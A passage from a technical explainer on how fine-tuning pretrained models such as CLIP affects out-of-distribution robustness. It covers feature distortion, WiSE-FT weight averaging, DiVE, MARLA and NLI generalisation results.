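All three networks are perfect on ID data, but the first two are wrong whenever x₂ isn't zero. Starting from the trained last layer avoids the error because ID predictions are already correct, so fine-tuning leaves the features unchanged. If the features are imperfect, fine-tuning still changes them, but a good last layer leaves less error to correct.

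Here the network fails on a kind of input that never appeared in its fine-tuning data. The relation between inputs and outputs stays the same, and no spurious feature is involved.

The general theorem gives a lower bound on the OOD loss at every moment of fine-tuning:

√L_OOD ≥ √σ_min × [(cos θ / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε].

- **σ_min** is the smallest eigenvalue of the OOD inputs' second-moment matrix. It is positive if these inputs vary in every direction.
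- **θ** is the largest angle between the directions that the pretrained features use and those absent from the training data.
- **k** is the number of features, and **w** contains the correct weights on the inputs.
- **φ** measures how far the initial last layer is from the correct one.
- **ε** is the error of the pretrained features.

With perfect features, ε is zero, and the bound guarantees some OOD error if the last layer is badly chosen, however early training stops. If ε is large, the bound falls below zero and is uninformative. Kumar and colleagues also prove that, with imperfect features, fine-tuning has lower ID error than linear probing because it can adjust the features to fit the data. Their proof that LP-FT avoids distortion covers only perfect features, where linear probing alone would be enough.

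Measurements on real networks support part of the explanation. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The ID features moved more, as predicted, but the difference is small, whereas in the linear network some features don't move at all. LP-FT moved both ID and OOD features by 0.0011 or less.

Feature distortion can't explain every loss. Training only CLIP's last layer left its features unchanged, but the resulting model's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 was just 0.3 points above the ordinary trend. Andreassen and colleagues found the same rise and fall in effective robustness whether they trained the whole network or only the last layer. Starting with a good last layer doesn't always prevent a loss either. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned from CLIP's zero-shot classifier, and OOD accuracy fell by 4.8 points.

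### Averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues found a simple way to recover most of the loss. Their method, WiSE-FT, averages each weight of the zero-shot model with the corresponding weight of the fine-tuned model:

θ_α = (1 − α)θ_zero-shot + αθ_fine-tuned.

Setting α = 0 gives the zero-shot model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Values in between trace a curve on the plot of OOD against ID accuracy. Picking one of the two models at random for each image would give accuracies on the straight line between the end points, with 81.4% ID and 71.0% OOD at the midpoint. The model with α = 0.5 reached 86.8% ID and 76.9% OOD, and was more accurate than both original models on ImageNet and on all five shifted sets.

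Averaging with α = 0.5 also raised OOD performance on other shifts. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the gains were 3.5 points on satellite images, 6.2 on wildlife photographs, about 2 on each of two rebuilt CIFAR-10 test sets, and 9.0 and 23.2 on two sets of video frames. ID performance fell by at most 0.3 points.

When the zero-shot and fine-tuned models differ only in the last layer, averaging their weights is the same as averaging their scores. The zero-shot model was more confident on most shifted images, while the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet. If one model scores "lemon" far above "orange" for a sketch and the other scores "orange" slightly above "lemon", the average score is higher for "lemon". The averaged prediction therefore tends to match that of the model that is better on each kind of image.

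It is less clear why this also works for all the layers of a deep network. Averaging the weights of two independently trained networks usually gives a network no better than chance. The fine-tuned model starts from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights, but Wortsman and colleagues do not establish why. Their method also requires a pretrained model that can already perform the task, so that there are two complete sets of weights to average.

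Averaging also makes the choice of settings less risky. With a smaller CLIP model, increasing the learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ changed ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 points but OOD accuracy by as much as 8 points. Increasing it from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ raised ID accuracy by 5 points and lowered OOD accuracy by 8. Developers who tune the learning rate for ID accuracy can therefore lose OOD accuracy without noticing.

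### When fine-tuning raises both accuracies

Miller and colleagues found a more favourable result on CIFAR-10 and on the satellite images in FMoW-WILDS. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned had higher ID and OOD accuracy than networks trained from scratch, and both groups followed the same linear trend. They did not follow the same trend on the wildlife photographs.

Miller and colleagues' comparison is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' satellite result, because fine-tuning can be better than training from scratch and still be worse than linear probing, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged. Miller and colleagues compared fine-tuned networks with networks that had no pretraining, and tested them on later years. Kumar and colleagues compared fine-tuning with linear probing of the same pretrained network, and tested it on other continents.

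Miller and colleagues also used ImageNet networks to classify CIFAR-10 images without fine-tuning, by restricting the networks' outputs to the matching classes. These models followed a different line from the ordinary trend, closer to equal accuracy on the original and rebuilt test sets. They were still somewhat less accurate on the rebuilt set. Because they had never trained on CIFAR-10, this gap suggests that the rebuilt set's images are harder for current models.

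One condition that favours fine-tuning is similarity between the two distributions. The CIFAR-10.1 images are so much like the training images that features adapted to one set also suit the other, and fine-tuning did almost 10 points better than linear probing on them.

The effect of fine-tuning on robustness also depends on the quality of the pretrained features, since poor features leave more to gain from changing them. Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 experiment with an older pretraining method, whose features gave about 10 points lower accuracy on ImageNet. Fine-tuning then reached 96% ID and 71% OOD accuracy, compared with 92% and 66% for linear probing.

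The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the pretrained model's accuracy on the shifted data. CLIP scored below 30% zero-shot on the satellite and wildlife shifts, so it had little accuracy to lose. On ImageNet-A it started at 77.7%, and fine-tuning lowered that by 12 points.

### Newer methods for vision-language models

In newer comparisons, ordinary fine-tuning still lowers the OOD accuracy of vision-language models such as CLIP. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2025) tests several alternatives on a smaller CLIP model, using the same five shifted sets as Wortsman and colleagues.

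| Model | ImageNet (ID) | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 58.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 54.9% |
| LP-FT | 81.7% | 60.3% |
| FLYP | 82.2% | 59.5% |
| SnD | 82.4% | 60.7% |
| ARF | 82.7% | 61.3% |
| DiVE | 82.5% | 63.2% |

FLYP fine-tunes the parts of CLIP that process images and text together, using the same image-caption matching as in pretraining. ARF adds practice on general images with captions, and SnD tries to keep the model's embeddings of such data where they were. DiVE, the method that Suzuki and colleagues introduced, lets the embeddings move but penalizes them for moving by different amounts or in different directions. If f₀ and f are the model before and during fine-tuning, the change for image x is

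u(x) = f(x) − f₀(x).

One penalty keeps the change in each image or caption embedding close to the average change, and another keeps the change in each image's embedding close to the change in its caption's. If all the embeddings move by the same vector, the distances between them stay the same. The penalties therefore counter the uneven movement that Kumar and colleagues describe.

Ordinary fine-tuning of the zero-shot model raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy. But across the six fine-tuned models, the two accuracies have a Pearson correlation of 0.84. OOD accuracy can therefore fall as one model is fine-tuned, even though fine-tuned models with higher ID accuracy tend to have higher OOD accuracy. The two rankings don't match exactly, since ARF has the highest ID accuracy and DiVE the highest OOD accuracy. DiVE was more accurate than the zero-shot model on four of the five shifted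 sets and 0.4 points less accurate on the fifth, ImageNet-R.

A similar change of rank occurs in adversarial fine-tuning, which trains a model on images altered to fool it. In *AGFT* (2026), TGA-ZSR did better than AGFT on ImageNet, but AGFT was more accurate on two shifted versions of ImageNet, whether or not the images were altered to fool the model.

### Rank-constrained adaptation

A developer can also avoid distortion by leaving the features alone and making only a small correction to the model's answers. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, developed a method of this kind, called MARLA, for cases where nobody knows which groups a model will fail on:

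1. Train a model by ERM on 80% of the training data.
2. On the other 20%, give each example a weight proportional to e^(γ(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. A higher γ gives more weight to likely errors.
3. Calculate the weighted covariance of the features and keep the k directions with the most variation, as the columns of a matrix V.
4. Learn a correction that uses only these directions.

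If e(x) is the list of features for input x and f(x) the list of class scores, the new scores are

f(x) + AᵀVᵀe(x).

The last step trains only the matrix A. A starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. The correction has rank at most k. With two classes and k = 10, A contains just 20 numbers.

Gourabathina and colleagues tested MARLA on seven datasets, including Waterbirds, CelebA and hospital records. Without group labels, it had the highest worst-group accuracy on five and came within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. It improved on ERM by 6.1 points on intensive-care records but by only 0.9 points on records of heart patients, where ERM already reached 93.3%.

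These results concern groups within a task, so they don't show how well the method preserves a pretrained model's accuracy at a new hospital or on a new style of image. Like the last-layer retraining that Kirichenko and colleagues used on Waterbirds, the correction can only reweight features the model already has. It also helps only if the model's errors on the held-out data identify the groups that will matter later.

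### Language models on several shifted test sets

A fine-tuned language model can keep its accuracy on one shifted test set and fail on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tracked OPT and OLMo2 models with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters during fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained the models on up to 128 examples from SNLI or MNLI and tested them on seven other datasets. The table gives results for the largest models after training on SNLI; guessing would score 50%.

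| Test data | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OLMo2 had higher in-distribution accuracy than the other model. Out of distribution, it was 16 points worse on SciTail and 20 points better on PAWS, so no single out-of-distribution test would have compared the two models fairly.

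To separate robustness from general improvement, Boglioni and colleagues predicted each OOD accuracy from ID accuracy across a model's checkpoints, then correlated the residuals for each pair of OOD test sets. A positive correlation means that checkpoints that do better than predicted on one test set tend to do so on the other. Some pairs had positive correlations in one model and negative ones in another, and neither larger models nor a different training set produced a consistent pattern.

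This experiment doesn't directly test feature distortion. Boglioni and colleagues reused the pretrained output layer instead of starting from a random one, and they trained only small, low-rank changes to the weights. Both choices should limit the distortion that Kumar and colleagues describe.

### Lost robustness and forgetting

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at tasks that the new training data don't cover, which is called forgetting. If someone fine-tunes CLIP on photographs of farm animals, lower accuracy on sketches of cows is a loss of robustness, because the task is the same, while lower accuracy on photographs of aeroplanes is forgetting. Suzuki and colleagues measure robustness on the five shifted versions of ImageNet and forgetting on ten other classification tasks.

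Papers don't always distinguish a loss of robustness from forgetting. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) took CLIP models adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet and swapped in their layers one after another. The middle and deeper layers lowered accuracy on datasets of flowers, food and cars, for both clean and attacked images. The paper calls these datasets out-of-distribution, but their classes differ from ImageNet's, so the result is closer to forgetting.

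Forgetting also depends on how much the new data differ from the original data. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026) suggests, based on experiments with BERT on sentence pairs, that fine-tuning on a similar domain can improve accuracy on the original one, while fine-tuning on a very different domain worsens forgetting.

Preventing forgetting doesn't necessarily preserve robustness. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 until it reached 92% on CIFAR-10, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. When they mixed ImageNet examples into the fine-tuning, ImageNet accuracy fell only to 63%, but effective robustness on the CIFAR-10 task was no higher than without them. The kind of old data may matter, since ARF, which also trains on general images and captions during fine-tuning, had better OOD accuracy than FLYP in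 Suzuki and colleagues' comparison. But ARF started from CLIP, which had far more robustness to preserve than a small network trained on ImageNet.
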